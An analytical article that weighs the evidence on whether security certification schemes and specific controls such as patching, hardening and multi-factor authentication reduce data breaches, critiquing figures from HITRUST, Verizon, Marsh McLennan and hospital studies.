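Pye Tait asked certificate holders how fully they would have adopted each of the five groups of controls if they had never certified. The averages ranged from 8.4 to 9.2 out of 10. Taken literally, these answers mean that the certificate changed very little. Pye Tait suggests that these organisations may have been security-minded already, or that they may overestimate what they would have done unprompted.

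There's some evidence for overestimation. One large employer told Pye Tait that, without Cyber Essentials, nobody would have been watching 500–600 of its machines that were near the end of their supported life. Among 53 organisations with ISO/IEC 27001 but not Cyber Essentials, 42% said they met only some of the Cyber Essentials controls. So at least some organisations would need to make real changes to their systems to get certified.

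### Suppliers who have to certify

Clark also said that organisations that require the certificate from their suppliers "experience fewer third party cyber incidents". Pye Tait had asked 315 certificate holders that use the scheme to manage supplier risk whether they had noticed a reduction in incidents. Of these, 8% had, 35% had not, and 57% found it too difficult to say.

Clark may have been thinking of St James's Place, the wealth manager that asked its partner businesses to get Cyber Essentials Plus. The NCSC quotes the firm's head of cyber security as reporting "around 80% reduction" in incidents.

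This is better evidence than the insurance figure in one respect, because St James's Place asked its whole network to certify, so the certified businesses weren't just careful ones that had volunteered. But the published statement doesn't give the number of incidents, the dates or a definition of an incident, and there is no comparison group. St James's Place may have tightened other security rules at the same time. It may also have acted after an unusually bad year, in which case incidents would probably have fallen anyway.

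St James's Place could fix much of this with its own records. If the 2,800 businesses were certified in different months, it could run a decent-sized difference-in-differences study, comparing those that already had the certificate each month with those still waiting for it.

### Two hundred vulnerabilities

A 2015 study by Such and colleagues avoided the selection problem by testing the Cyber Essentials controls against known software vulnerabilities instead of counting incidents at firms. According to Pye Tait's summary, the controls mitigated 99% of 200 vulnerabilities that attackers could exploit over the internet. Without the controls, none were mitigated.

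A 2019 follow-up looked at 20 small and medium-sized firms in four sectors, where 137 vulnerabilities applied to at least one firm. The controls fully mitigated 69% of these vulnerabilities, partly mitigated another 29%, and did not mitigate the remaining two (1.5%). Full and partial mitigation together covered 98.5%, but partial mitigation may still leave an attacker a way in.

These percentages assume that the controls are in place and working. One of the five controls is installing security updates, which removes a known vulnerability once the software's maker has released a fix, so the assumption partly guarantees a high percentage. The study can't show whether certified firms install the updates.

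The percentages also give every vulnerability equal weight, although attackers use some far more than others. The controls would stop a much smaller share of attacks if criminals relied heavily on the two unmitigated vulnerabilities. Tricking an employee into sending money doesn't require a software vulnerability, so the study provides little evidence about that kind of fraud.

The comparison with no controls also overstates the benefit of certification, because most uncertified firms have some controls. Pye Tait cites a 2023 government survey in which 20% of businesses said they followed the Cyber Essentials controls in all five areas, far more than had the certificate.

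The study is evidence about *w* in the earlier formula, the chance that a working control stops an attack, for attacks on software vulnerabilities. It still gives a reason, independent of which firms choose to certify, to expect some benefit. It also fits the scheme's origins. Anne W recounts that government investigators studied attacks on several large organisations and concluded that one or more of the five controls would have stopped them.

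### HITRUST's breach-free environments

HITRUST's *Trust Report 2026* (2026) gives the share of certified environments that did not report a breach in each of four years:

| Year | No reported breach | Reported breach |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 99.36% | 0.64% |
| 2023 | 99.36% | 0.64% |
| 2024 | 99.41% | 0.59% |
| 2025 | 99.62% | 0.38% |

HITRUST also says that 0.56% of certified environments reported a breach "over the prior four years". That number matches the average of the four yearly rates, so it is probably the risk in a single year. An environment that stayed certified for all four years, with the average risk each year, would have had about a 2.2% chance of reporting a breach.

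HITRUST learns of breaches in three ways. Contracts require certified organisations to report them. For r2, the highest level of certification, an outside assessor must ask about breaches after one year. HITRUST also monitors public sources for breaches that nobody reported.

This involves more checking than a voluntary survey, but it still depends on the organisation noticing the breach and deciding that it happened inside the certified environment. Public sources are a weak check on that decision because most breach notices no longer explain the attack, let alone name the affected system.

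The assessor's one-year check applies only to r2, while the share of new customers choosing e1, the entry level, rose from 47.6% in 2023 to 67.7% in 2025. If e1 environments tend to be smaller, or if HITRUST hears about fewer of their breaches, the overall rate could fall even if security did not improve.

HITRUST writes that the improvement since 2022 is "not accidental". Judging whether chance could explain it requires the number of environments, which HITRUST doesn't give alongside the rates. With 1,000 environments, the change from 2024 to 2025 would be a difference of about two breaches.

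### A comparison with 40%

HITRUST compares the breach rate in its certified environments with four surveys in which 40% to 47% of organisations had experienced a breach. It suggests the difference shows that its kind of certification "materially reduces the likelihood of a breach". On these figures, certified environments look about a hundred times safer.

Much of that gap comes from the surveys' definitions. The British figure of 43% is from DSIT's *Cyber Security Breaches Survey 2025* (2025), the previous edition of the survey discussed earlier, and covers any breach or attack, including phishing. A phishing email alone wouldn't be a breach of a HITRUST-certified environment. Shaping Portsmouth's *2025 UK Cyber security Breaches Survey* (2025) attributes the British figure's fall from 50% a year earlier mainly to fewer micro and small businesses identifying phishing attacks.

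The other three surveys have different problems. KPMG surveyed only companies with revenue above $1 billion. According to HITRUST, the Talker Research and Munich Re surveys asked whether a company had ever had a breach, while HITRUST's rate covers one year.

The 2025/2026 British survey found that 3% of businesses had a cyber crime other than phishing. That might be a fairer figure to compare with HITRUST's 0.38%, and it is about 8 times as high instead of 113 times.

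The remaining gap could come from comparing environments with organisations. A certified environment may be a single product or data centre. Suppose a company has ten separate environments, each with the same 0.38% yearly risk as a HITRUST-certified one. The chance that at least one has a breach is

$$1 - (1 - 0.0038)^{10} \approx 3.7\%$$

which is higher than the 3% for British businesses. Real environments don't have equal or independent risks, and most small businesses don't have ten of them. Still, the sum shows that an ordinary environment could have a breach rate as low as HITRUST's while the company around it had an ordinary rate too.

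HITRUST also has evidence from US health care. Organisations must report breaches of health data to the government, which listed 710 for 2025, and HITRUST found that none of the 50 largest occurred in an environment it had certified. The strength of this evidence depends on what share of the systems at risk were certified. If 2% were, and certification had no effect, there would be a 36% chance of finding none in the top 50. If 10% were, the chance would be about 0.5%, and the result would be strong evidence for HITRUST. Checking all 710 breaches would be a better test.

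The complaint about environments matters less for a hospital that sends patient records to a supplier's certified system, because a breach of the supplier's marketing database may not affect it. For that hospital, 0.38% is closer to the right number than a rate from a survey of whole companies would be. Even if HITRUST missed four out of five breaches, the rate would be only 1.9%.

HITRUST's figure supports the claim that reported breaches of certified environments are rare. To show that certification made them rare, HITRUST would need the breach rate of similar uncertified environments, perhaps at the same companies, or of the same environments before certification.

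### Judging compliance after a breach

Verizon's investigators judged whether breached firms complied with PCI DSS after they knew about the breaches. Verizon's statement that none of these firms was fully compliant is therefore hard to interpret as evidence that full compliance prevents breaches, although it sounds like the strongest of the three claims.

A forensic investigator examines a firm after a breach to find the cause. PCI DSS has hundreds of requirements, covering areas such as access, updates and monitoring, so the fault that let the attackers in usually violates at least one of them, and the investigator records the firm as non-compliant. A firm with the same fault but no breach is never examined this way. It may hold a valid certificate because its assessor or scanner missed the fault, or because the fault appeared after the assessment.

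Full compliance is also a very high bar. Take a standard with 250 requirements, and a firm that meets each one on 99% of days, independently of the others. On a given day, the chance that it meets all 250 is

$$0.99^{250} \approx 8\%$$

so 92% of such firms would fail a perfectly strict inspection on any day, breached or not. If 20 of them had a breach for reasons unrelated to compliance, there would be an 18% chance that none of the 20 was fully compliant. Over a long series of investigations this explanation gets weaker, since a few compliant victims should turn up eventually. The investigators' knowledge of the breach remains a problem however many firms they examine.

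Verizon's statement would be more informative if it separated the lapses that let the attackers in from other lapses. If attackers used an unpatched payment server, that is evidence that patching it would have helped, but an overdue policy review at the same firm is little evidence that compliance would have prevented the breach. To test whether compliance protects firms, investigators would need to inspect firms that had no breach just as thoroughly, or use compliance records from before the breach.

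The standard requires firms to keep their controls working all year, so a firm that lets them lapse after the assessment has failed the standard. This is the best defence of the standard, and a reasonable one for its requirements, but it doesn't help a customer, who sees only the certificate and can't tell which certified firms have lapsed. The customer needs to know what share of firms with a valid certificate had a breach. Verizon's statement gives neither the number of those firms that had a breach nor the total number that held a valid certificate.

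## What do independent studies find about compliance and breaches?

University researchers have less reason than the certification schemes to want a favorable result, because they don't sell certificates. But their data is worse, because most rely on breaches that became public. This leaves out many incidents, and the causes of the others are often missing.

Much of the independent research concerns American hospitals. Federal law requires hospitals to protect patient data and disclose breaches, and a commercial database lists the technology used at about 80% of them. Researchers can therefore match a hospital's security measures to its later breaches, which is much harder for software companies.

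### Buying security before a breach

*Proactive Versus Reactive Security Investments in the Healthcare Sector* (Kwon and Johnson, 2014) studied whether it matters if a hospital buys security before a breach (proactive) or in response to one (reactive). The sample was 2,386 hospitals over five years, according to *How Far Does Prevention Go When Securing Health Care Data?* (Johnson, 2013). A Temple University course summary, *Week 13 Reading Summary (HK)*, gives the years as 2005–2009.

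The study used a Cox hazard model, which estimates how breach rates differ between hospitals with different characteristics. In a version of the analysis that measured security in money, each unit of proactive investment was associated with a 4% lower breach rate (a hazard ratio of 0.960), and each unit of reactive investment with a rate only 0.2% lower (0.998). The table doesn't give the unit, so a hospital can't work out how much protection a given sum would buy.

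The evidence for a difference between proactive and reactive investment is weaker than those ratios suggest. Before conversion to ratios, the estimates are −0.041 for proactive and 0.002 for reactive investment, with standard errors of 0.017 and 0.018. If the estimates are independent, the gap between them is about 1.7 times its standard error, and researchers usually want about 2. Only hospitals that have had a breach can make a reactive purchase, so the comparison also mixes the effect of timing with the effect of whatever led to those breaches. The model includes a correction for self-selection, but it works only if the researchers have correctly modelled why hospitals buy.

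Proactive investment was linked to a smaller reduction in breaches at hospitals under legal pressure, a finding that is more relevant to compliance. At these hospitals, each unit of investment was associated with a breach rate about 1% lower (a ratio of 0.960 × 1.032, or about 0.99), compared with 4% lower without that pressure. The Temple University summary suggests that a hospital facing a mandate may try to satisfy it instead of analysing its own threats.

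In the same table, however, the breach rate for a hospital with no measured investment was about a fifth as high under legal pressure as without it (a ratio of 0.212). The law may have pushed hospitals into basic precautions that the study didn't count, leaving less for extra spending to achieve, or the places with such laws may have differed in other ways. Either way, the study doesn't show that legal requirements fail to reduce breaches.

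An earlier paper by the same pair, *Health-Care Security Strategies for Data Protection and Regulatory Compliance* (Kwon and Johnson, 2013), studied compliance directly, using data from 243 hospitals and a model that allows breaches and compliance to affect each other. At hospitals with mature security operations, breaches hurt compliance, but compliance had no effect on actual security. These hospitals probably have the least to gain from a rule because they already do much of what it requires. The study measured *perceived* compliance, which may differ from what an auditor would find.

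### Attesting for federal money

*Meaningful Healthcare Security* (Kwon and Johnson, 2018) comes closest to a before-and-after study of a certificate. The US government offered hospitals money to adopt electronic health records. To qualify, a hospital had to attest that it met a standard called "meaningful use", which was also meant to make hospitals focus on protecting patient data. Kwon and Johnson matched hospitals that had attested to Stage 1 of the standard with similar hospitals that had not, then used difference-in-differences to compare the change in breaches between the two groups.

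The result depended on the type of breach and the time since attestation:

| Type of breach | Short term | Later |
|---|---|---|
| External, such as hacking | Fewer | No further improvement in the following year |
| Internal, accidental | More | Fewer |
| Internal, malicious | No link | No link |

This design is better than any the certification schemes have used in published work on their own members. But it can't separate the effect of attestation from the effects of other changes a hospital makes at the same time.

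The new record system was itself a very large change of that kind. Staff who are learning new software may send records to the wrong person, which would explain why accidental breaches first rose and later fell. The software may also log who opened which record, so that the hospital notices mistakes it used to miss. In either case, the study measures the combined effect of new software, an attestation and some security work. A company that gets a SOC 2 report without replacing its main system makes a rather different set of changes.

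The drop in external breaches is the most encouraging result for certificates. If it is real, hospitals made some improvement in order to attest and then stopped improving, as one would expect from organisations working towards a deadline.

### How researchers measured symbolic adoption

*Symbolic adoption* means adopting a measure to look legitimate without changing how the organisation works. Angst, Block and colleagues (2017) compare it to putting an alarm sticker on a house that has no alarm. Their paper, *When Do IT Security Investments Matter?*, examines whether symbolic adoption explains why hospitals continued to have breaches while buying more security technology.

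The study covers more than 5,000 hospitals from 2005 to 2013 and 938 breaches. It counts how many of ten technologies each hospital had, including firewalls, encryption, intrusion detection and fingerprint scanners. But the database doesn't record whether anyone used the technology properly, so a hospital whose staff investigated every intrusion alert looks the same as one whose staff ignored them all.

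So the researchers inferred symbolic adoption in two steps. First, they used a statistical method called a growth mixture model to sort the hospitals into two groups by how their chance of a breach changed over the nine years. The chance climbed steeply in one group and stayed fairly flat in the other. The model gives each hospital a probability of belonging to each group, so a borderline hospital counts partly in both.

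The researchers then checked which kinds of hospital tended to be in the group with the steep climb. Their theory predicted that symbolic adopters would be older, smaller, for-profit, faith-based, slower to adopt new technology, part of smaller hospital systems, and engaged in teaching. All but the last prediction were right. Teaching hospitals were more likely to be in the flat group, and the researchers later attributed this to teaching and research needing good IT. Because the other six predictions matched, they labelled the climbing group "symbolic" and the flat one "substantive".

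The label is therefore partly circular. The model put hospitals in the symbolic group because their breaches increased, so the rise in breaches among symbolic adopters isn't a separate finding. These hospitals may in fact have adopted symbolically, but confirming that would require observing what they did in practice.

The symbolic group seems to have been small. By 2013, its estimated chance of a breach in the model was about 38 percentage points higher than the other group's. Only 121 hospitals had a breach that year, so the symbolic group is unlikely to have contained many more than 320 hospitals (121 ÷ 0.378), or about 5% of the total. That is probably too few to support a theory about how hospitals in general adopt technology.

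The way Angst and colleagues counted breaches adds to the problem. When a company that owns many hospitals had a breach, they counted one for every hospital it owned, reasoning that most such companies share a patient index. The 938 breaches therefore include some events counted more than once. One breach at a for-profit chain could move many for-profit hospitals into the symbolic group at once. For-profit hospitals did have about 83 times the odds of being in that group, with a 95% interval from about 6 to more than 1,000.

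### More technology, more breaches

In the same study, hospitals with more security technology had more breaches. Across all the hospitals, each additional technology was associated with about 40% higher odds of a breach in 2005, and the association grew slightly stronger over time.

Angst and colleagues conclude that technology works better at substantive hospitals, where staff integrate it into their routines. Their estimates give this conclusion little support. The effect of an extra technology on the log odds of a breach started at 0.38 in the substantive group and rose by 0.02 a year. In the symbolic group it started at −0.12 and rose by 0.06 a year. After eight years, that gives

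$$\text{substantive: } e^{0.38 + 8 \times 0.02} \approx 1.7 \qquad \text{symbolic: } e^{-0.12 + 8 \times 0.06} \approx 1.4$$

In 2013, each additional technology was associated with 70% higher odds of a breach at substantive hospitals and 40% higher odds at symbolic ones. The link worsened faster in the symbolic group, but the difference (0.06 versus 0.02) is only about 1.3 times its standard error, so it could easily be due to chance.

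Security technology such as firewalls presumably doesn't cause breaches. The researchers suggest that hackers may pick hospitals that advertise their security, or that more technology is a sign of more valuable data. The way they counted breaches could also explain the link. They counted every breach in a chain against each of its hospitals, and a hospital in a big chain probably also has more technology than a small independent one.

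Symbolic adoption may still be common and harmful. To measure the harm, researchers would need to identify symbolic adoption without relying on breach data, for example by checking whether anyone responds to a test alert. They could then test whether hospitals that ignore their alerts later have more breaches than hospitals that have the same products and respond.

### Can financial auditors predict breaches?

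The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires American listed companies to report on their internal controls. Managers give their own assessment under section 302, and outside auditors also examine the controls over financial reporting under section 404. Those controls overlap with security, since someone who can log in to the accounting system without permission can change the accounts.

*The Information Content of Sarbanes-Oxley in Predicting Security Breaches* (Westland, 2018) matched the reports of 3,398 listed firms from 2005 to 2015 with 213 public breaches at 184 of them. Its main finding is that breaches were about 8.5% more frequent at firms that received a negative opinion from their auditor. If that were right, it would be evidence that an outside audit of controls can distinguish safer firms from riskier ones.

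The result contradicts the paper's own table. The analysis estimated the number of days until a firm's next breach, with a baseline of 2,048 days. In the table, a favourable audit opinion changed this by −175 days, so firms with effective controls would have their next breach sooner. The text gives the change as 175 days later, which is the source of the 8.5%. The estimate has a standard error of 120 days, so it's compatible with no effect. The text also gives the variation explained by the model as about two thirds, but the table gives 0.66%.

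Another claim in the paper is that auditors had issued adverse opinions in 100% of credit card breaches and about 33% of insider breaches. These percentages match regression coefficients (−0.995 and about −0.33), which are not shares of breaches. The full collection contains only 12 cases of card fraud. The regression includes only firms that had a breach, so it could at best show which kind of breach a firm had. The audit reports provided almost no information about whether the breach was hacking.

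*A Review of Empirical Literature in Information Security*, by Sokol and Wang, describes a study by Li, No and Boritz in which an increase in audit fees was associated with a lower likelihood of later breaches. Higher fees may pay for more thorough work. But auditors also charge more after a severe breach, and because severe breaches are rare, most firms that have just had one won't have another soon, whatever their auditors do.

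### A duty to disclose

Lawmakers can also try to reduce breaches without requiring any controls. Between 2003 and 2018, every American state and the District of Columbia passed a breach notification law, which requires organisations to tell people when their data has been exposed. In theory, firms would invest in security to avoid embarrassment, lawsuits and lost customers.

Vaaler and Greenwood (2023), in *Do US State Breach Notification Laws Decrease Firm Data Breaches?*, found no decrease in the number of breaches or records exposed. They used difference-in-differences on breaches from 2005 to 2019, which was possible because states passed these laws in different years. The result held for different types of breach and versions of the law, including those that let victims sue. They describe the effects as "precisely estimated nulls", meaning the estimates are close to zero with small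 margins of error.

The margins apply to *reported* breaches, and a notification law is meant to increase reporting. Suppose a state has 1,000 breaches a year, of which 30% become public. If a law prevents 200 of them and raises the public share to 37.5%, the number of public breaches stays at 300, even though actual breaches have fallen by a fifth.

Comparing states is also difficult because, as Vaaler and Greenwood explain, the laws usually apply according to where the victims live. A firm in a state without a law still had to notify its customers in California. If that firm improved its security because of California's law, the comparison group improved too, and the estimated effect would be too small.

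Data on identity theft partly avoid the reporting problem because they come from consumers' complaints rather than firms. Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti found that the laws reduced identity theft caused by breaches by 6.1%, according to Sokol and Wang. Vaaler and Greenwood also found a decrease from 2005 to 2010, but no significant change over the full fifteen years. People who hear about a breach can freeze their credit or watch their accounts, so a fall in identity theft doesn't necessarily mean firms became more secure.

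A firm with no firewall can comply fully with a breach notification law by sending its letters on time, but it would fail Cyber Essentials, which requires controls to be in place beforehand. The null result for notification laws is therefore weak evidence about certificates. It does bear on one common argument for them, that customers who can see how secure a firm is will reward the secure ones. Customers learned a good deal about breaches from these laws, but their reaction doesn't seem to have been strong enough to make breaches visibly rarer.

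### What about ISO/IEC 27001 and SOC 2?

There seems to be no sound published study of breaches before and after companies get ISO/IEC 27001 certification or a SOC 2 report, even though many customers demand one or the other.

Some studies are relevant but don't test whether compliance reduces breaches. Pandey's thesis compares certified and uncertified organisations across 40 major breaches, and identifies access control, operations security and supplier relations as the areas of the standard that matter most. Because all 40 cases are breaches, they can help identify what went wrong but can't show whether certified organisations have fewer breaches. Sokol and Wang describe a study of share-price crashes that uses ISO/IEC 27001 certification as an indicator of good security management without testing whether it is one.

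Studies are scarce partly because the data are hard to get. Certification bodies are reluctant to share lists of certified firms for competitive reasons, according to Malliouris and Simpson (2019) in *The stock market impact of information security investments*. SOC 2 reports are confidential, and accounting researchers have mostly ignored them. Recent surveys of auditing research focus almost entirely on audits of financial statements, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance article *Cyber Risk and Voluntary Service Organization Control (SOC) Audits*. Schoenfeld (2024) describes the paper behind that article, *Cyber risk and voluntary Service Organization Control (SOC) audits*, as one of the first systematic analyses of SOC audits.

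Researchers have found it easier to study what investors think. An *event study* compares a company's share price around some piece of news with what the market as a whole would have led one to expect:

$$\text{abnormal return} = \text{actual return} - \text{expected return}$$

The results conflict even for the same standard. Malliouris and Simpson looked at 145 Cyber Essentials certificates among Britain's 350 largest listed companies and found that share prices rose more than expected. For 76 ISO/IEC 27001 certifications around the world, prices did worse than expected. But they also cite a study by Deane and colleagues of 111 American announcements of ISO/IEC 27001 certification, where prices did better than expected by a total of 0.72% over the day before the announcement and the day itself. Sokol and Wang report that Hsu, Wang and Lu found no evidence that ISO/IEC 27001 certification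 affects company performance.

The samples may explain part of the conflict. Deane and colleagues used news announcements, which companies are more likely to make when they expect a good reaction. Malliouris and Simpson built their British sample from lists of certificates and a manual search, and these sources sometimes disagreed about a certificate's date. If investors didn't notice the certificate on the date the study used, any price movement that day had another cause.

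Even a clear result wouldn't show whether certificates prevent breaches. Investors have no private data on incidents, so a price change reflects their guess about future profits, which a certificate could raise without preventing any breaches. For a company worth $10 billion, 0.72% is $72 million, and investors might expect that much from new contracts that require the certificate. They might also mark a company down because certification is expensive or because, as Malliouris and Simpson suggest, they suspect it of hiding a breach.

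Studies of investors' opinions have the same limit. The American Accounting Association's *The Impact of Cybersecurity Risk Management Examinations and Cybersecurity Incidents* summarises a study of SOC for Cybersecurity, a related type of examination. Investors thought better of a company's financial auditor when the auditor also examined the company's security, but their opinion reversed after the company had an incident. Investors seem to treat the examination as a sign that incidents are less likely, but it is still unknown whether they are right.

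### Similar hospitals, different answers

Studies disagree most sharply about whether security spending reduces breaches. Kwon and Johnson found in 2014 that hospitals that invested early had fewer breaches, while Angst and colleagues found that hospitals with more technology had more breaches. Both studies used the same database of hospital technology and covered overlapping years.

The studies probably disagree partly because they counted breaches differently. For 2005–2010, Kwon and Johnson identified 234 hospitals with at least one breach. Angst and colleagues found 515 in the same public sources, and think the difference arose because they counted every hospital in an affected group. A choice that more than doubles the number of cases can easily change the sign of a small effect.

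The studies also differ in how they handle timing. Kwon and Johnson separated purchases made before a breach from those made after one. Angst and colleagues averaged each hospital's investment over as many as nine years, so technology bought in 2010 because of a 2006 breach counts towards the investment that is supposed to explain that breach. They tested for this problem by relating each year's technology to breaches in later years, and report that the results barely changed. This makes reverse causation a less likely explanation, but the counting rule is still a possible one.

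The studies agree more closely that owning security products isn't enough. *Where is IT in Information Security?* followed 260 American listed firms over eight years and also concluded that investment in security alone may not prevent breaches unless the firm combines it with greater awareness of threats. Some studies also agree that the benefits take time to appear. Accidental breaches fell only some time after hospitals attested to meaningful use, and Angst and colleagues estimate that substantive adopters needed at least a year before their risk levelled off. A study that counts breaches for only six months after certification could therefore miss a benefit, or even find harm.

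Studies of external requirements have found mixed results. Attestation was associated with fewer external breaches at first, and legal pressure was associated with a lower breach rate among hospitals that had invested little. Compliance had no measurable benefit for hospitals whose security was already mature. Requirements may help organisations that lack basic security measures and do little for the rest, but this is a guess because the studies defined compliance differently and none set out to test this explanation.

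They also combine measures that may have very different effects. Angst and colleagues, for example, gave a fingerprint scanner the same weight as a firewall in their count of ten technologies. If a few of the ten stop many attacks and the others stop almost none, a hospital could double its count without becoming much harder to hack.

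## Which security measures go with fewer incidents, and do certificates test for them?

The 93 controls in ISO/IEC 27001 probably don't matter equally. If a handful of them stop most attacks, a certificate is worth much more when the auditor tests that handful strictly.

Experts' opinions do little to show which measures work best. Axon, Erola and colleagues (2021), in *Practitioners’ Views on Cybersecurity Control Adoption and Effectiveness*, asked 30 security practitioners about 20 widely recommended controls, and most of them rated every one as effective or very effective. Agrafiotis, Creese and colleagues, in *The Relative Effectiveness of widely used Risk Controls*, reviewed the literature and talked to people in the industry, and found little evidence of a clear way to measure how well a control works. Ranking controls requires data on which organisations had each control and which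 of those organisations then had an incident.

### Eighteen studies

For *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy*, the review that found no randomised trials, Woods and Seymour searched for such data in earlier academic reviews and white papers from insurers and brokers, and asked a few practitioners for suggestions. They included studies that covered real systems facing real attackers and related security measures to an outcome that matters to the whole organisation. They excluded studies from before 2017 because ransomware has changed the threat since then. Of the 18 remaining studies, 11 came from industry and seven from universities.

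The studies tested 128 measures in total, but defined and counted them too differently for an average to make sense. Woods and Seymour instead looked for measures that repeatedly ranked near the top across studies.

Reducing the *attack surface*, which is everything an attacker can reach and try to exploit, came first. It includes open network ports and remote-login tools that face the internet. Much of it comes from a company's size. In one study of web-hosting companies, the number of addresses and domains a company managed explained 71% of the variation in abuse, and dozens of security indicators explained only another 3%. A company can reduce the rest by *hardening* its systems, which means switching off what it doesn't need and replacing weak default settings.

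Patching quickly came second. In several studies that scanned companies from outside, how quickly a company installed security updates predicted insurance claims better than almost anything else.

Both results make technical sense, since an attacker can't exploit a service that isn't running or a flaw that no longer exists. But the ranking is biased toward measures that are easy to study. An outside scan can detect an open port or an old version of a program, but not whether anyone reads the security logs. Some controls may rank low only because few researchers have tested them.

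Woods and Seymour conclude that how an organisation implements a control matters more than whether it has the control. The two controls they found most promising fit this conclusion. Nearly every company installs updates, but companies differ in how fast they do it and on how many machines. Woods and Seymour found no evidence to justify making any specific control compulsory. Most of their evidence came from companies with something to sell, yet it mainly supported routine maintenance, which is hard to sell. They reasonably take this as a sign that commercial bias didn't determine the result.

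### What the insurers' ratios mean

The largest number in the review comes from Marsh McLennan's *Using data to prioritize cybersecurity investments*, a 2023 report by a company whose businesses include one of the world's biggest insurance brokers. Marsh McLennan asks its clients hundreds of questions about their security. It matched the answers to a year of claims, from November 2020 to November 2021, and calculated a ratio for each question:

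$$\text{ratio} = \frac{\text{chance of a claim among organisations that answered no}}{\text{chance of a claim among organisations that answered yes}}$$

A ratio of 2 means that organisations without the control were twice as likely to have a claim. The ratio was 5.58 for hardening, 2.92 for *privileged access management* (here, controlling who has administrator rights on each computer), and 2.19 for aiming to fix high-severity flaws within seven days.

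A high ratio doesn't mean that a control would prevent the most incidents if everyone adopted it, because nearly everyone may have it already. That is the case for hardening: 96% of organisations answered yes. The report gives an overall rate of 9.6% for claims and notices of possible claims. If that rate applies to the organisations that answered these questions, the ratios imply the following:

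| Control | Ratio | Already have it | Rate with it | Rate without it | Fall in total if everyone had it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardening | 5.58 | 96% | 8.1% | 45.3% | 15% |
| Privileged access management | 2.92 | 35% | 4.3% | 12.5% | 56% |
| Seven-day target for high-severity flaws | 2.19 | 24% | 5.0% | 11.0% | 47% |

The figures in the last column are right only if the control causes the whole difference, which is unlikely. Marsh McLennan tested each control on its own, and an organisation that manages administrator rights carefully probably does many other things well. The report warns against multiplying the ratios for this reason.

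The hardening figure is also based on very few organisations. If 1,000 answered the question, only 40 said no, and about 18 of those had a claim or a notice. Organisations in that 4% may well lack any basic IT management, so the 5.58 may reflect general neglect as well as missing hardening.

The patching question asks only about the organisation's *target*, so an organisation that aims for seven days and takes sixty could truthfully answer yes. Oddly, the same target for the more dangerous "critical" flaws had a lower ratio, 1.57. This may be because many organisations rush to fix critical flaws, while only the best-run ones set such a short deadline for flaws one level less severe.

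Coalition, an insurer that scans its customers' systems from outside, found a ratio of 3.69 for software that its maker no longer supports, the highest in Coalition's study, according to Woods and Seymour. Such software can cause incidents because it gets no more security updates. But a single unresolved critical vulnerability raised the chance of a claim by only 33%. The much larger figure for unsupported software suggests that it, too, is partly a sign of neglect.

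Some companies sell *security ratings*, which combine many outside measurements into one score. Bitsight's *Make better cybersecurity decisions with trusted data analytics* describes a study in which Marsh McLennan compared thousands of organisations that had incidents with others that had none, and found 14 Bitsight measures that correlated with incidents. According to Woods and Seymour, the overall score was the best predictor of claims and patching speed was the second best. SecurityScorecard, a competitor, also worked with Marsh McLennan and also found patching speed to be the second-best predictor. The two studies may share many of the same claims, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent studies would be.

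A rating can help an insurer set a price without showing the customer what to fix, but it doesn't solve the insurer's problem of judging risk. Pain and Romanosky (2026) report in *Strengthening Cyber Resilience Through Insurance* that insurers still struggle to tell their customers apart by level of risk, partly because they can't see much of what happens inside a company.

### Does a second login factor stop 99% of attacks or 31%?

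The estimated effect of multi-factor authentication varies the most between studies. Woods and Seymour report that Meyer and colleagues found it reduced the risk of compromise for Microsoft accounts by 99%. In Marsh McLennan's data, organisations that required it for remote logins, administrators and sensitive systems had only about 31% fewer claims and notices (a ratio of 1.44).

The two numbers may not conflict at all. The Microsoft study counts hacked accounts, while Marsh McLennan counts everything that leads to a claim or notice, including attacks that never involve a login. If 31% of those events would start with a stolen password, and the second factor stops 99% of them, then

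$$0.31 \times 0.99 \approx 31\%$$

of all events would disappear. The 31% starting share is an assumption chosen to show that the results are compatible. In the earlier formula for compliance software, this is the difference between *w*, the chance that a working control stops an attack, and *a*, the share of incidents that it could affect.

Incomplete coverage also weakens the control at company level. Suppose all but two of a company's 200 accounts have a second factor. An attacker who buys the passwords to 20 random accounts has a 19% chance of getting at least one that is unprotected. The company can truthfully report 99% coverage, but the attacker may need only one account. Woods and Seymour also suspect that inconsistent roll-out explains part of the gap. They add that Marsh McLennan's clients may face more skilled attackers than the average Microsoft user.

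The results for individual answers in Marsh McLennan's report are stranger. Requiring a second factor for remote logins had a ratio of 1.25, but requiring one for administrators had a ratio of 0.85, and for sensitive systems 0.84. Taken literally, the two ratios below 1 mean that organisations with these requirements had more incidents than those without them.

This result could come from how insurers chose their customers. They were already turning away applicants with poor controls, so an organisation they insured without multi-factor authentication may have looked safe in other ways. Some organisations may also have switched it on after an attack. Either would make the control look less useful than it is.

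The broker Marsh McLennan published only its ten strongest results, plus multi-factor authentication as a special case. Woods and Seymour call multi-factor authentication the least effective of the eleven controls that the broker tested, but it may have tested others with even lower ratios and left them out.

### Six basic controls in Israel

Gandal and colleagues tried to measure cause and effect using a government survey that 2,500 Israeli firms were legally required to answer. The 2,020 firms that responded reported which of 20 security measures they used and whether they had to handle a cyber attack in the past twelve months.

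The study focuses on six measures that are fairly easy to adopt:

- a strong password policy
- keeping systems up to date
- two-factor authentication
- software that detects malware on computers and servers
- no unsupported software
- encryption of data, files and email

To correct for the misleading positive link in the raw data, the researchers used an instrumental variable, namely whether a firm had implemented the security guidance, over 140 pages long, that the Israeli cyber directorate published in June 2017. The analysis covers the 993 firms that knew of the guidance and compares the 384 that said they had fully implemented it with the rest.

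After adjustment for size, industry and other traits, firms that had implemented the guidance were 15.4 percentage points more likely to have all six controls, and about 5.8 points less likely to have had an incident. Dividing one by the other gives the estimated effect of the controls:

$$\frac{-5.8\ \text{points}}{15.4\ \text{points}} \approx -0.38$$

The study's best-known result is that six basic controls reduce the chance of an incident from 80% to 42%, a fall of 38 percentage points. Both percentages are the model's estimates for the riskiest kind of firm, a large one with high revenue that sells online and uses cloud services. Among all 993 Israeli firms in the study, 46% had an incident.

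The estimate is also very uncertain. Its standard error is 22 points, so a 95% interval runs from a fall of 81 points to a rise of 5. The study reports a p-value of 0.09, which is above the usual 0.05 threshold, although the result is significant at that level in a one-sided test.

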